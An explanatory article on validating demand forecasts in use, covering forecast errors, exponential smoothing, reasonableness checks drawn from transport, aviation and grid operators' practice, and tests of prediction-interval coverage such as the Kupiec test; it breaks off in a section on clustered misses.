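# Checking a demand forecast in use: reasonableness checks, interval coverage and detecting out-of-control errors

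## What it means for a demand forecast to be valid

A demand forecast is an estimate of how much of something people will want in a coming period, whether a product, help-line support, emergency care or electricity. Organisations use these forecasts to set purchase orders, staff rosters and generating schedules. Most forecasts come from a forecasting model, a rule that analysts fit to past demand and then leave running. Hospitals in England, for instance, plan shifts and beds with a model that predicts demand on accident and emergency (A&E) departments. In *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks* (December 2025), the UK government reports that 50 National Health Service organisations use it. NHS England's *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions* reports that the model forecasts up to three weeks ahead and is about twice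 as accurate as a baseline model.

A figure like that describes the period in which the developers measured it, and demand can change afterwards. Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020) note in *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* that engineers can forecast a city's electricity load a day ahead with an error below 2%, using data on weather, the calendar and past consumption. Such models assume that similar days at similar times of year have similar loads, which stopped being true during the lockdowns of spring 2020. Chen and colleagues compared published day-ahead forecasts for days in April 2019 and April 2020. In California the over-forecast rose from 1.28% to 5.39%, although people had by then stayed at home for over a month and operators had adjusted their algorithms by hand. In Germany an under-forecast of 3.51% became an over-forecast of 2.49%.

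A demand forecast can go wrong even when the software works and the data are correct, and the error may be hard to notice. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives a travel example. Past data show that 60% of guests have booked by 30 days before arrival, but travellers then start booking later, and only 40% have booked by that point. A forecaster who scaled up 400 early bookings by the old share would expect about 667 guests when 1,000 were on their way.

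A demand forecast is valid in practice while its errors and its stated uncertainty remain good enough for the orders or rosters that depend on it. This standard doesn't require the model to be literally true, since Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, describes a model as a mathematical representation of reality that is usually approximate. Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, uses the phrase "actionably wrong", because a model can be a poor account of how the data arose and still serve the decision at hand, while another can look fine on average but fail in the periods that matter. When a forecast stops being valid and nobody notices, inventory control suffers. Gardner (1985), in *CUSUM vs Smoothed-Error Forecast Monitoring Schemes*, notes that an undetected rise in demand damages customer service and an undetected fall builds up excess stock.

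### Forecast errors

The forecast error is actual demand minus the forecast made for that period. If the forecast was 100 units and customers wanted 112, the error is +12. A positive error means the forecast was too low.

Measuring actual demand needs care because most organisations record sales instead. *Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026), a design for a pharmaceutical forecasting system, distinguishes the two because sales can fall short of what customers wanted when stock runs out. If the forecast is 100 units, the shelf holds 105 and customers want 120, the error calculated from sales is +5, but the true error is +20.

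An error also belongs to a particular distance into the future. Chatfield writes it as

e_n(h) = x_{n+h} − x̂_n(h)

where n is the time at which the forecaster makes the forecast, h is the number of periods ahead (the horizon), x is the observed value and x̂ the forecast. With h = 1 this is the one-step error, for example the error of a forecast made on Sunday for the week that follows. Larger values of h give multi-step errors, which for nearly all methods tend to grow with the horizon. The hospital forecast for three weeks ahead therefore needs its own record of errors, and good results at one day ahead would not vouch for it.

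### Simple exponential smoothing

Inventory systems with thousands of products often use a very simple method. NIST's *Forecasting with Single Exponential Smoothing*, part of an engineering statistics handbook from the US standards institute, gives its formula in two equivalent forms:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (actual demand − old forecast)

new forecast = α × actual demand + (1 − α) × old forecast

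The smoothing constant α lies between 0 and 1, and each new forecast is the old one plus α times the last error. With α = 0.2, the latest week's demand has a weight of 0.2, and each earlier week has four fifths the weight of the week after it (0.16, 0.128 and so on). The method has no term for trend or season, so today's forecast is the same for every future week.

Take one product as a standing example. Its weekly demand varies independently around a mean of 100 units with a standard deviation of 10, following a normal distribution, and a planner forecasts it by exponential smoothing with α = 0.2. Five weeks might run like this:

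| Week | Forecast | Actual demand | Error | Next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 108 | +8.0 | 101.6 |
| 2 | 101.6 | 95 | −6.6 | 100.3 |
| 3 | 100.3 | 112 | +11.7 | 102.6 |
| 4 | 102.6 | 97 | −5.6 | 101.5 |
| 5 | 101.5 | 103 | +1.5 | 101.8 |

The five signed errors average +1.8. Bias is an average error that differs from zero, but five weeks are too few to establish it here, because chance alone often moves a five-week average three or four units from zero. NIST's handbook page has a clearer example of bias, in which exponential smoothing with α = 0.3 lags a short series that climbs from 6.4 to 22.4. Eight of the nine errors are positive, and all nine average about +4. The forecast is adjusted after every observation, but each adjustment closes only part of the gap.

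The mean absolute deviation, or MAD, is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. In the table it is 6.7. Many systems keep a running MAD that needs no stored history. In Gardner's notation, the new MAD is α times the size of the latest error plus (1 − α) times the old MAD. When errors follow a normal distribution, the MAD is about 0.8 of their standard deviation, so planners can estimate the standard deviation by multiplying the MAD by 1.25, as Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Single Exponential Smoothing* does for its prediction limits. The MAD is not always calculated the same way. Infor's *Forecast MAD*, the documentation of a planning package that uses the figure for forecast alarms and for safety stock (the reserve against unexpectedly high demand), lists three formulas, one of which measures deviations from average demand instead of from the forecast. For a seasonal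 product, these two kinds of deviation could give very different results.

*On the Calculation of Safety Stocks when Demand is Forecasted* (Prak, Teunter and Syntetos, 2017) splits the forecast error when nothing is wrong into two independent parts. The first is the variation of demand around its true mean, which in the example has a variance of 10² = 100. The second is the variation of the forecast around that same mean, which for exponential smoothing has a variance of α/(2 − α) times the variance of demand, here 0.2/1.8 × 100 = 11.1. The two add up to 111.1, so the one-step errors should have a standard deviation of about 10.5 and a MAD of about 8.4. The errors in the table's five weeks were smaller than this.

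The second part matters more for anyone who orders several weeks at a time. If today's forecast is 3 units too high, it is 3 units too high for each of the next four weeks, so the errors in those weeks are correlated even though demand is not. The variance over four weeks is 4 × 100 + 16 × 11.1, which gives a standard deviation of 24.0. Adding four one-step variances as if the errors were independent gives a standard deviation of only 21.1. A planner who used the smaller figure would need 14% more safety stock than they calculated, even though the model is sound.

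### A range for the average and a range for next week

In everyday use, "confidence interval" can mean a range for mean demand or a range for next week's demand. Suppose an analyst has 100 weeks of demand with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and forecasts next week with the plain average. The average has a standard error of 10/√100 = 1, so a 95% confidence interval for mean demand is about 100 ± 2. Next week's demand will also vary around that mean with a standard deviation of 10. Combining both sources of error gives a standard deviation of √(10² + 1²) = 10.05, so the 95% prediction interval for next week's demand is about 100 ± 20.

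With 10,000 weeks of data, the confidence interval would shrink to ±0.2, but the prediction interval would hardly change, because no amount of history removes the ordinary variation from week to week.

Chatfield prefers the term prediction interval for the second kind because it concerns a future value, which is still random when the forecast is made, whereas a confidence interval usually concerns a fixed but unknown quantity. He notes that some textbooks call it a confidence interval. Minitab's *Types of confidence intervals used for prediction* illustrates the difference with a call centre that schedules staff from a model of daily calls. Tomorrow's roster has to cover tomorrow's calls, so the centre needs the range for a single day. In the product example, a buyer who read 98 to 102 as the range for next week and stocked 102 units would run short in about 42% of weeks. An auditor who made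 the same mistake would find five weeks in six outside the range and reject a good model.

For the exponentially smoothed forecast, the 95% prediction interval is 1.96 × 10.5, or about ±20.7. It is a little wider than the interval around the 100-week average because the smoothed forecast gives more weight to recent weeks and so varies more. Planners accept the extra width because, as Prak and colleagues point out, mean demand in practice stays constant only for a limited time, and nobody knows when the current mean began. Checking whether real intervals contain the share of outcomes they should requires a separate test.

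### In control and out of control

Manufacturing engineers had to distinguish ordinary variation from problems long before forecasters borrowed their terms. ASTM (2021), a standards body, describes a process as in statistical control when its only variability is inherent and due to chance causes. Disturbances with a specific cause appear as a spike, a shift, a trend or a change in variability.

For a forecast, the process is the series of errors. It is in control when the errors scatter randomly around zero with a steady spread, and out of control otherwise. The size of any one error is weak evidence of either state. In the example, errors of at least 18 in either direction occur in about one week in eleven when nothing has changed, so a single error of +18 is little cause for alarm. A run of positive errors such as +5, +6, +4, +7, +5, +6, +7, +5 deserves more attention, although each is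 smaller than the normal MAD of 8.4.

Forecast errors can be perfectly in control while the forecast itself is too imprecise to be much use, as can happen when a product's demand swings by 40 units either way. Calling the errors random is also a slight simplification, even in the running example. A high week raises the next forecast, which makes the next error a little more likely to be negative, and the correlation between neighbouring errors is −0.1. This is small enough to ignore for most purposes, but it means that methods that assume independent errors are only approximate.

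### Fitting the past, forecasting new data, and keeping it up

Analysts often support a model by showing how closely it fits the data they used to build it. Chatfield insists that the residuals, which are the differences between those data and the fitted values, are not true forecasting errors, because the analyst chose the parameters using all the data up to the end of the series. True forecasting errors are typically larger. When Chatfield and a colleague fitted neural networks to a standard series of airline data, the standard deviation of the one-step errors was typically about twice as large outside the fitting period as inside it. More complicated networks fitted the data more closely but produced less accurate forecasts.

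A test on data that the model has not seen is therefore much better evidence, but it covers only one period and cannot show whether demand will keep behaving as it did then. For example, the models that produced the California forecasts of 2020 would have passed such a test a few months earlier.

A model's age does not in itself make its forecasts invalid. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) compared retail models under schedules that ranged from frequent retraining to none at all. The accuracy of the point forecasts hardly changed between schedules, except for CatBoost, a tree-based model. The paper attributes this to stable demand in both datasets, without marked trends or shifts. For probabilistic forecasts on one of the datasets, the differences between schedules were statistically significant, so a model's point forecasts and its uncertainty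 estimates can hold up differently over the same period.

Regular updating does not guarantee a valid forecast either. Katz separates re-estimating a model's parameters from re-specifying the model, which means choosing a new form. Exponential smoothing updates the forecast every week, but its form does not include a trend. If demand for the example product climbed by one unit a week, the forecast would settle about five units below demand.

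Checking a model in use involves three questions, each of which needs different evidence. The first is whether the forecast is plausible, which someone can judge before the outcome is known by comparing the forecast with history, other forecasts and what staff know about the coming weeks. The second is whether the prediction intervals hold. Judging this takes many outcomes, because a single one falls either inside or outside the interval and is little evidence about a stated 95%. The third is whether the errors are still random around zero, which depends on their order and sign as well as the number of hits and misses. If the forecast were five units too low each week, about 92% of outcomes would still fall inside the 95% interval. Coverage would look nearly acceptable, but the planner would be short by some 260 units over a year.

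In the running example, demand changes more abruptly. Mean demand is 100 for 20 weeks, then rises to 115 in week 21 and stays there. The standard deviation remains 10, and the planner keeps smoothing with α = 0.2. A forecast near 100 for week 21 is consistent with all the demand recorded so far, and actual demand that week still has about a 70% chance of falling inside the 95% interval. From that week on, the errors tend to be positive, and the planner must decide how many weeks of them to see before acting.

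## Reasonableness checks before the outcome is known

Before week 21 begins, the planner in the running example has a forecast near 100 and no outcome to compare it with. A reasonableness check is any test that can be run at this point. It can draw on history, other forecasts, staff knowledge, the records behind the forecast and the model's response to altered inputs. It can show that a forecast is implausible or is based on bad data, but it cannot show that the forecast is accurate.

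Reasonableness checks may be the only test of a long-range forecast for years. The Federal Highway Administration's *Travel Model Validation and Reasonableness Checking Manual* (2010) is a guide for analysts who forecast road traffic and public transport use in American cities. It separates validation, which compares a model's results with observed traffic, from checks on a future year. In those checks, analysts compare the forecast with the model's own results for the present and ask whether the differences make sense.

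### Faults in the records

The easiest checks are of the data. In Kazemzadeh and Naderi's pharmaceutical design, these run before any outcomes arrive and cover whether the records are recent and complete, whether units have changed, whether unexpected categories have appeared and which products are included. A small data error can distort the forecast for weeks. Suppose a clerk enters a week's demand of 108 units as 9, because the warehouse counts in cases of 12. Exponential smoothing with α = 0.2 would cut a forecast of 100 to 81.8. If a missing record were recorded as zero, the forecast would fall to 80 and would still be about 8 units too low after four weeks of normal demand.

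Some products really do sell nothing in some weeks, so a rule against zeros would not solve this. Kazemzadeh and Naderi therefore give separate labels to a true zero on a normal trading day, a closed outlet, an incomplete data feed and a stock-out. A serious fault holds back all the forecasts it affects, while a local one holds back only a single product's forecast, and any total published without that product must carry a note that it is missing.

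Late records also distort the measured error of the previous forecast. Suppose customers want 115 units in week 21, but one depot reports late and the system shows 98 on Monday morning. The forecast of 100 appears to have an error of −2 when the true error is +15, and exponential smoothing lowers the next forecast to 99.6 instead of raising it to 103. Kazemzadeh and Naderi warn that a low error measured against incomplete sales records gives false assurance. They measure accuracy only once the sales figures are final under a stated rule.

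Bad observations can spoil a good model. The Federal Highway Administration's manual describes an analyst whose roadside counts are too low because of how a crew collected them. To match the counts, the analyst might lower the model's number of trips per household or raise its number of people per car, which would make the model wrong everywhere. The manual advises checking the data before adjusting the model.

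### Sales that fall short of demand

When stock runs out, recorded sales give only a minimum for demand, and statisticians call such data censored. Suppose the buyer in the running example stocks 105 units every week. When mean demand is 100, the shelf empties in about 31% of weeks and recorded sales average 98. If mean demand rises by 15 units to 115, the shelf empties in 84% of weeks and average recorded sales rise by only 6 units, to 104.

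The error can also compound. If the buyer orders exactly the forecast of 100, sales average 96, so the forecast tends to fall, the next order is smaller and sales fall again, even though demand has not changed. A large safety stock prevents this because the shelf rarely empties.

The check counts the weeks in which sales equalled the available stock. It shows where the history understates demand but not by how much, because inventory records don't include customers who left without buying, so Kazemzadeh and Naderi only flag the affected periods. Estimating the lost sales requires another model with its own assumptions and tests.

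### Limits on level and growth

A limit holds back any forecast outside a set range, which helps catch typing errors and trends that a model has extended too far. The Federal Highway Administration's manual gives 40 to 60 vehicle-miles a day as a reasonable range for a household in a large urban area, and 30 to 40 in a small one. Such ranges become outdated. The same manual reports a national average of 41 miles per household in the 1990 travel survey and 58 in the 2001 survey, though changes in survey methods explain part of the increase. A limit of 20% either side of the 1990 average would have excluded the 2001 average.

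The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks the forecasts that airports submit to support new runways and terminals against its own projection for each airport, the Terminal Area Forecast. *Forecast Review and Approval Instructions* (Hines, 2024), sent to FAA field offices, requires the forecast for an airport with a control tower to differ from the FAA's by less than 10% at year 5 and less than 15% at year 10. If the FAA projects 200,000 take-offs and landings in year 5, the airport's figure must be between 180,000 and 220,000. The FAA does not normally approve forecasts beyond year 10, but it may accept years 11 to 20 "for planning purposes" if the annual growth rate is within half a percentage point of its own.

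Guidance from the FAA (2008) already used the 10% and 15% tolerances, but it allowed officials to settle a disagreement by adjusting the Terminal Area Forecast, the airport's forecast or both. Under the 2024 rules, the published Terminal Area Forecast stays fixed until its next edition, so an airport that spots a change before the FAA does may have to wait. Agreement within 10% shows only that the two forecasts are close to each other, and both may rest on the same economic projections.

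Hines illustrates a limit on growth with an aircraft type that makes 170 take-offs and landings a year at an airport. Hines calls a forecast of 19% annual growth, said to bring the total to 508 in five years, "aspirational rather than realistic" and says it does not justify building for that aircraft. The figures are also inconsistent, because 19% annual growth would bring the total to only about 406 after five years. Reaching 508 would take growth of more than 24% a year.

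Some limits come from physical capacity rather than history. According to Hines, one airport gate can typically handle at most 8 to 10 turns a day, where a turn is one aircraft's arrival and departure. A forecast of 250 turns a day at 20 gates is therefore unrealistic whatever the trend. The limit applies to flights, not to the number of people who want to fly. In such cases, the FAA asks for both a constrained and an unconstrained forecast and treats the difference as latent demand.

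### Last year, last week and the naive forecast

A naive forecast repeats an earlier value, such as last week's demand or demand in the same week last year. It takes almost no work to produce, so a more elaborate model should be more accurate. Kazemzadeh and Naderi list several baselines for daily sales, including the last value, the value seven days earlier, a moving average and the planning forecast already in use.

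In the running example, the naive method of repeating last week's demand gives errors with a standard deviation of 14.1, because demand in the two weeks varies independently. The MAD is 11.3 for the naive method and 8.4 for exponential smoothing. The ratio of smoothing's MAD to the naive method's is 0.75, so smoothing removes a quarter of the average error. Kazemzadeh and Naderi use a ratio of this type, the mean absolute scaled error, whose denominator is the naive method's average error over the data used to build the model. A ratio above 1 means the model's average error is larger than the naive method's was over that earlier period.

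The ratio depends on past outcomes, so it evaluates the method. To check a single forecast, a planner can compare it with the naive forecast. If a model is usually within 5% of last year's figure and is now 40% above it, someone should be able to name the reason, perhaps a promotion or a holiday that has moved. Last year's figure should also be checked, since stock may have run out that week. With simple exponential smoothing, comparing the forecast with last week's figure doesn't help, because the gap is always 0.8 times the last error.

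For transport projects, the Federal Highway Administration's manual reproduces a series of comparisons from federal guidance. Analysts compare a past year with the present, the present with a future in which nothing new is built, that future with one that has modest improvements, and the modest improvements with the full project. Population and jobs account for most of the differences in the earlier comparisons and new transport for most in the later ones, so the cause of an odd jump in the forecast is easier to trace. A forecast of little growth can also be reasonable, because a road that is already full may carry little more traffic in 20 years than it does now.

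### Parts that should add up

Forecasts for regions or products should add up to the forecast for the whole. If they do not, a region may be missing or the system may have counted something twice. Even if the total is correct, the parts may be wrong, because their errors can cancel. In one example from the Federal Highway Administration's manual, modelled traffic for a region is within 0.1% of the observed total, but it is 5% too high on main city roads and 3% too low on freeways.

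Prediction intervals do not add up in the same way. If five products like the one in the running example each have a 95% interval of ±20.7 units and vary independently, the interval for their total is about ±46, not the ±103 obtained by adding the endpoints. Kazemzadeh and Naderi point out more generally that consistent point forecasts do not make the intervals consistent.

Smaller parts also need wider tolerances. The manual quotes these from Florida's transport department, for the gap between modelled and observed travel in a year that analysts can already measure:

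| Quantity compared | Acceptable gap | Preferable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle-miles, all roads | ±5% | ±2% |
| Vehicle-miles, freeways | ±7% | ±6% |
| Vehicle-miles, collector roads | ±25% | ±20% |
| Transit boardings, whole region | ±9% | ±3% |
| Transit line with over 20,000 passengers a day | ±20% | ±15% |
| Transit line with under 1,000 passengers a day | ±150% | ±100% |

A bus line with 500 passengers a day could thus be modelled at 1,200 and still pass. The manual describes these figures as guidelines and states that meeting them does not make a model valid. Participants in a 2008 meeting of practitioners agreed that fixed standards tempt analysts to manipulate a model until it passes, and that a looser match from sound methods is better than a tight match from questionable ones. The counts are also noisy, so an analyst who matches a one-day count exactly has partly fitted the model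 to random variation.

### Changing an input on purpose

Another test is to alter an input and see whether the forecast moves in the right direction by about the right amount. In the running example, adding 10 units to last week's demand should raise the next forecast by 2. Any other result means the software has a fault.

For a traffic model, the manual suggests multiplying all trips by 1.5. Total vehicle-miles should rise by a similar factor if the roads are fairly empty, and by more if they are congested. Analysts can also remove a major bridge from the modeled network and see where the traffic goes, or add a lane to a minor road and confirm that the effects stay local. Nobody knows the true answer for a network that does not exist, so the manual proposes that a panel of planners write down what they expect before they see the model's results. The analysts then have to explain any differences.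 These tests can reveal an input that has the wrong sign or no effect, but they can't show which inputs will change.

Many organisations also monitor whether live inputs have drifted from the model's training data. Kazemzadeh and Naderi treat drift as a reason to investigate rather than proof that accuracy has worsened. A heatwave may push temperatures above any in an ice-cream seller's records while the model still forecasts sales well. Inputs can also look normal when their relation to demand has changed. In April 2020, for example, electricity forecasters could not tell from the calendar and the weather that offices had closed.

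### Intervals that suddenly widen

A sudden widening of a prediction interval can indicate a faulty record or a real problem ahead. In the running example, suppose a data-entry mistake produces one forecast error of 60 units. With a smoothing constant of 0.2, the running MAD rises from 8.4 to 18.7, and the 95% interval for the following week widens from about ±21 to ±46. The forecast may move by only 12 units, so the mistake is easier to notice in the interval.

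The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, issues such warnings by grading the risk of forecast error two days ahead. ERCOT's *Forecast Variability Report* (2026) grades a possible under-forecast of demand as low below 1,500 megawatts (MW), medium up to 3,000 MW and high above that. For the peak hours of 12 June 2026, the risk was low for demand but high for wind output, and therefore also high for net load, the demand that remains for other power stations after wind and solar. An operator who checked only the demand forecast would have seen no reason to hold extra reserves.

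### How US grid operators vetted data-centre requests

The growth of data centres has forced grid operators to make these checks on a very large scale. Companies often ask the local utility for a connection years before they plan to build a data centre, and they may never build it or may use less power than they requested. Forecasters have to judge how much of each request will become actual demand.

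*Long-term Load Forecast for 2025* (Lamb and Morris, 2025) explained that a 2023 state law required ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, to accept as reasonable any load that an officer of a transmission company attested to by letter, and that ERCOT had little data with which to verify those letters. The companies' figures implied a peak of 218 gigawatts (GW) in 2031, compared with a summer peak of 85 GW in 2024.

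ERCOT used its own records to adjust the loads in its forecast. *2025 RTP Load Update* (Haesler, 2025) reports that only 55.4% of the load in officers' letters with 2024 start dates was in service by February 2025. Data centres due to start between 2022 and 2024 were drawing 49.8% of the power they had requested. ERCOT therefore counted loads with signed contracts at 100% and those with only an officer's letter at 55.4%, then multiplied the data centres in the second group by a further 49.8%. A 100 MW data centre with only an officer's letter entered the forecast as 100 × 0.554 × 0.498 = 27.6 MW. The adjusted peak for 2031 was between 150 and 156 GW.

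S&P Global reported that on 4 June 2025 ERCOT filed a fuller explanation of why it should not have to use the higher figure, and the state regulator approved the change the next day. The method is open and repeatable, but multiplying the two percentages is questionable. If the data centres behind the 49.8% include some that had not yet opened, the calculation counts part of the shortfall twice. Some of the load missing in February 2025 may also have been delayed rather than cancelled.

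The problem returned on a larger scale in 2026, when ERCOT (2026) published a preliminary forecast of 367,790 MW for 2032, more than four times the record peak of 85,508 MW from August 2023. In its monthly report for June, ERCOT (2026) conceded that few stakeholders considered the figure credible for market planning. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the regulator a choice between another discount, based on how many expected projects had started up, and a count of the large loads that qualified for "Batch Zero", the first group of projects to go through a new connection process. ERCOT recommended Batch Zero because it was a firmer starting point and its criteria had received more industry scrutiny, although the figures would not be final until mid-August. The regulator agreed on 18 June.

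*Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026) reported that data centres made up almost 90% of the queue. By August, a pause on new data-centre connections threatened to change the forecast again, according to *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026).

PJM, which runs the grid across 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, labelled each project firm or non-firm and let only firm projects affect its capacity market, in which it pays generators to be available in future years (PJM, 2025). It assumed that a data centre takes at least 36 months to reach full demand and uses 70% of its stated capacity, unless the applicant supports another figure. According to Power Magazine, loads due within three years need a signed service or construction commitment, and PJM scales down later projects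 by their likelihood of completion. A 100 MW request could thus count as 70 MW in PJM's area with firm commitments, 100 MW in Texas with a contract, or 27.6 MW in Texas with a letter.

PJM also checked the total requests against national projections from several sources, using its estimate that about 40% of data centres were in its area. It then reviewed the economic data in its model, because growth from a data centre could be counted twice, once as a request and again as regional economic growth. PJM's 2026 forecast was lower than the previous year's through 2032, partly because of the changes to large loads and partly because of new assumptions about electric vehicles and the economy. For the 2027 forecast, PJM (2026) planned to add an independent data-centre forecast and an informal review by the states.

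None of this shows whether 70% or 27.6% is right. PJM plans to find out by publishing its past data-centre forecasts every May beside the load that utilities recorded (Boyd, 2026, *Data Center Accuracy Report*).

### A plausible forecast that is wrong

The forecast for week 21 passes all of these checks, even though mean demand is about to rise to 115. The records are fresh and in the right units, the shelf has not been empty, and the forecast of 100 units is close to both last week's demand and the long-run average. The regional forecasts add up to the total, a change in the input has the right effect, and the interval is no wider than usual.

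Studying the sales history more closely would not have warned the planner, and neither would comparing the forecast with another based on the same history. Only outside information could have done so, such as a call from a customer or news that a competitor was closing. Hines accepts this limitation in the FAA's rules. He writes in the memo that "reality trumps an approved forecast", and an approval remains valid only until activity departs significantly from the forecast's assumptions.

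### An implausible forecast that is right

Now suppose the planner does get a call saying that a new customer has signed an order for 15 units a week from week 21, and raises the forecast to 115. The company's software blocks any forecast more than 10% above the recent average, so it rejects 115 even though that forecast is correct. If it trims the figure to 110, the planner will be 5 units short in an average week. If it restores the model's forecast of 100, the expected shortfall in the first week will be 15 units.

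The same thing happened with real demand on the Texas grid. DiGangi (2026), in *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs*, reports that over six weeks from late July, weekly average peak loads all exceeded a record set in 2023. A forecaster who rejected any forecast above that record would have rejected correct forecasts six weeks in a row, at the time of year when the grid had the least room for error. Growing demand will eventually exceed a limit based on past demand.

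It is better for the limit to stop a forecast without changing it, so that someone can check the figure and either correct it or override the limit with a reason. In Kazemzadeh and Naderi's design, the system records each override's new value, reason, supporting evidence, author and time, and keeps the original forecast. The override can then be judged later. If demand in week 21 is 112 units, the model's forecast of 100 is off by 12 and the planner's 115 is off by 3, so the override reduced the error by 9 units.

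Overrides need a standard of evidence, or planners could approve any figure. The FAA leaves a new route out of an airport's main forecast unless there is a published schedule or a letter of firm intent from the airline. A company officer with the authority to commit the airline must sign the letter, which states the aircraft type, flight frequency, destinations and expected start. Without either, the route goes into a separate "conceptual" scenario. The FAA can replace the main forecast with that scenario once airline schedules, flight records or written commitments show that it is coming true.

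Texas also relied on signed letters, but little more than half of the load in them arrived on time. Those letters came from the companies that would deliver the power, whereas the FAA wants a signature from the airline that will fly the route. The equivalent in the running example is the customer's signed order, which is much better evidence for 115 than a sales manager's assurance that the customer is keen.

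## Whether prediction intervals contain what they promise

A long record of outcomes can show whether prediction intervals have been about the right width. Nominal coverage is the share of outcomes that the intervals are meant to contain, such as 90%, and empirical coverage is the share that they did contain. If 45 of 52 weekly outcomes fell inside 90% intervals, the empirical coverage was 86.5%, and the other seven outcomes were misses. Sound 90% intervals would have at least seven misses in about one year in four, so seven misses alone don't show that the intervals are too narrow.

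### Building an interval from past errors

The usual prediction interval is the forecast plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation of past forecast errors. The multiple comes from the normal distribution and is 1.645 for a 90% interval. In the running example the one-step errors have a standard deviation of 10.5, so a forecast of 100 has a 90% interval of 100 ± 17.3, or 82.7 to 117.3. A system that stores only the MAD, here 8.4, can estimate the standard deviation as 1.25 × 8.4 = 10.5, which gives the same interval.

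A planner can also build the interval directly from past errors, without assuming a normal distribution. For a 90% interval from 100 past errors, the planner drops the five lowest and the five highest, then adds the lowest and highest remaining errors to the forecast. If those errors are −14 and +25 and the forecast is 100, the interval is 86 to 125. This method can handle lopsided errors, but each limit depends on a few extreme weeks. A 99% interval leaves out only one error in 200 on each side, and few products have enough history to estimate its limits.

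The errors used to build a prediction interval must come from forecasts made before the outcomes were known, at the same number of weeks ahead as the interval. In Chatfield's airline example, residuals from the fitting period were only about half as spread out as the errors of such forecasts, so a 95% interval based on them would contain only about 67% of outcomes.

### Why intervals are often too narrow

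Many formulas treat the model's parameters as known. If the planner in the running example uses the standard deviation of demand, 10, and ignores the error in the estimated mean, the 90% interval contains 88% of outcomes. Estimating the standard deviation from only ten errors, while still multiplying by 1.645, gives about 87% coverage. These losses of coverage are small, but they add to any from other causes.

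Using the wrong form of model lowers coverage more, especially at long range. When demand climbs by one unit a week, the smoothed forecast for next week is about 5 units too low, so a 90% interval of the usual width contains 86% of outcomes. The forecast for ten weeks ahead is 14 units too low, and its interval contains only 62%.

Errors may also not follow a normal distribution. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 10, but demand is slightly below the forecast in most weeks and far above it in a few, following a shifted exponential distribution. A 90% interval that assumes normal errors then contains 93% of outcomes, and every miss is above the upper limit. The 99% interval contains only 97%, and demand exceeds its upper limit in 2.8% of weeks instead of 0.5%, a shortfall that checking coverage only at 90% would not reveal.

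Finally, demand can change after the analyst has fitted the model. If the standard deviation of weekly demand rises from 10 to 15, the old 90% interval contains about 73% of outcomes. No formula based on the earlier data can allow for such a change.

### How many misses are too many

Suppose the planner has issued 90% intervals for 52 weeks. If the true coverage is 90% and the misses are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution with mean 52 × 0.1 = 5.2 and standard deviation √(52 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 2.2. The table gives the chance of seeing at least a given number of misses when the true coverage is 90% and when it is 80%.

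| Misses in 52 weeks | Chance if true coverage is 90% | Chance if true coverage is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 14% | 84% |
| 9 or more | 7% | 74% |
| 10 or more | 3% | 61% |
| 11 or more | 1.3% | 47% |
| 12 or more | 0.5% | 34% |

Ten misses should therefore cause concern. One miss or none is also a warning, because sound intervals would produce so few in only about 3% of years, and intervals that are too wide lead to excess stock.

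A planner who investigates at ten misses will overlook 80% coverage in 39% of years. To detect it more reliably takes longer. With a 5% chance of rejecting sound intervals and an 80% chance of catching the bad ones, the number of outcomes needed is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 85

That is about 20 months of weekly data or seven years of monthly data. Telling 85% coverage from 90% takes about 316 weeks, or six years, and demand will probably have changed by then.

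A company with 1,000 products collects 1,000 outcomes every week, but these are much weaker evidence about coverage than 1,000 independent outcomes would be. A heatwave or a public holiday moves the demand for many products together, so many outcomes can fall outside their intervals at once.

Very large samples create the opposite problem. With 100,000 independent outcomes, a test would reject an empirical coverage of 89.8% for 90% intervals, a difference no buyer would notice. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) therefore proposes a tolerance that engineers set in advance, and a one-sided version that rejects only intervals that are too narrow. Wide intervals make sense for a robot near a cliff edge, but they lead a buyer to hold extra stock, so a buyer would want limits on both sides. Valentin also warns against testing many levels at once.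 A sound model has about a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten independent tests at the 5% level, and the simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests.

### The Kupiec test

The standard test of the miss rate comes from banking. Banks estimate a daily loss that they expect to exceed on only 1% of days, called the value at risk, and supervisors need to know whether the estimate holds. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, gave a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the record is under the observed miss rate and under the promised one. With x misses in n outcomes and a promised miss rate p, the statistic is

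LR = 2 × [x ln(x / (np)) + (n − x) ln((n − x) / (n(1 − p)))]

The test rejects the intervals at the 5% level when the test statistic exceeds 3.84. For 52 weeks of 90% intervals, the statistic is 0.01 with five misses, 2.6 with nine and 4.0 with ten. It is 2.8 with two misses and 5.5 with one, so the intervals pass with two to nine misses. The 3.84 threshold is an approximation for large samples, and with 52 weeks the test rejects intervals whose true coverage is 90% about 6% of the time.

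Bank supervisors adopted a simpler check, which counts the days when a bank's loss exceeds its 99% limit. Under the framework that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) published in 1996, a bank should see about 2.5 such days in 250 trading days. Up to four cause no concern, five to nine bring scrutiny, and ten or more lead supervisors to presume that the model is faulty. An accurate model would still produce five or more in 11% of years, and a model that misses twice as often as it should would produce four or fewer in 44% of years. The supervisors acknowledged concerns about the "imperfect nature of the signal" when they introduced the framework.

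### Misses that come together

The Kupiec test ignores the order of the misses. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, objected that most earlier work tested only the overall miss rate and assumed that errors had a constant spread, even when they clearly did not. If a model's intervals have the same width throughout, they are too wide in calm periods and too narrow in volatile ones, but the overall miss rate can still be correct.

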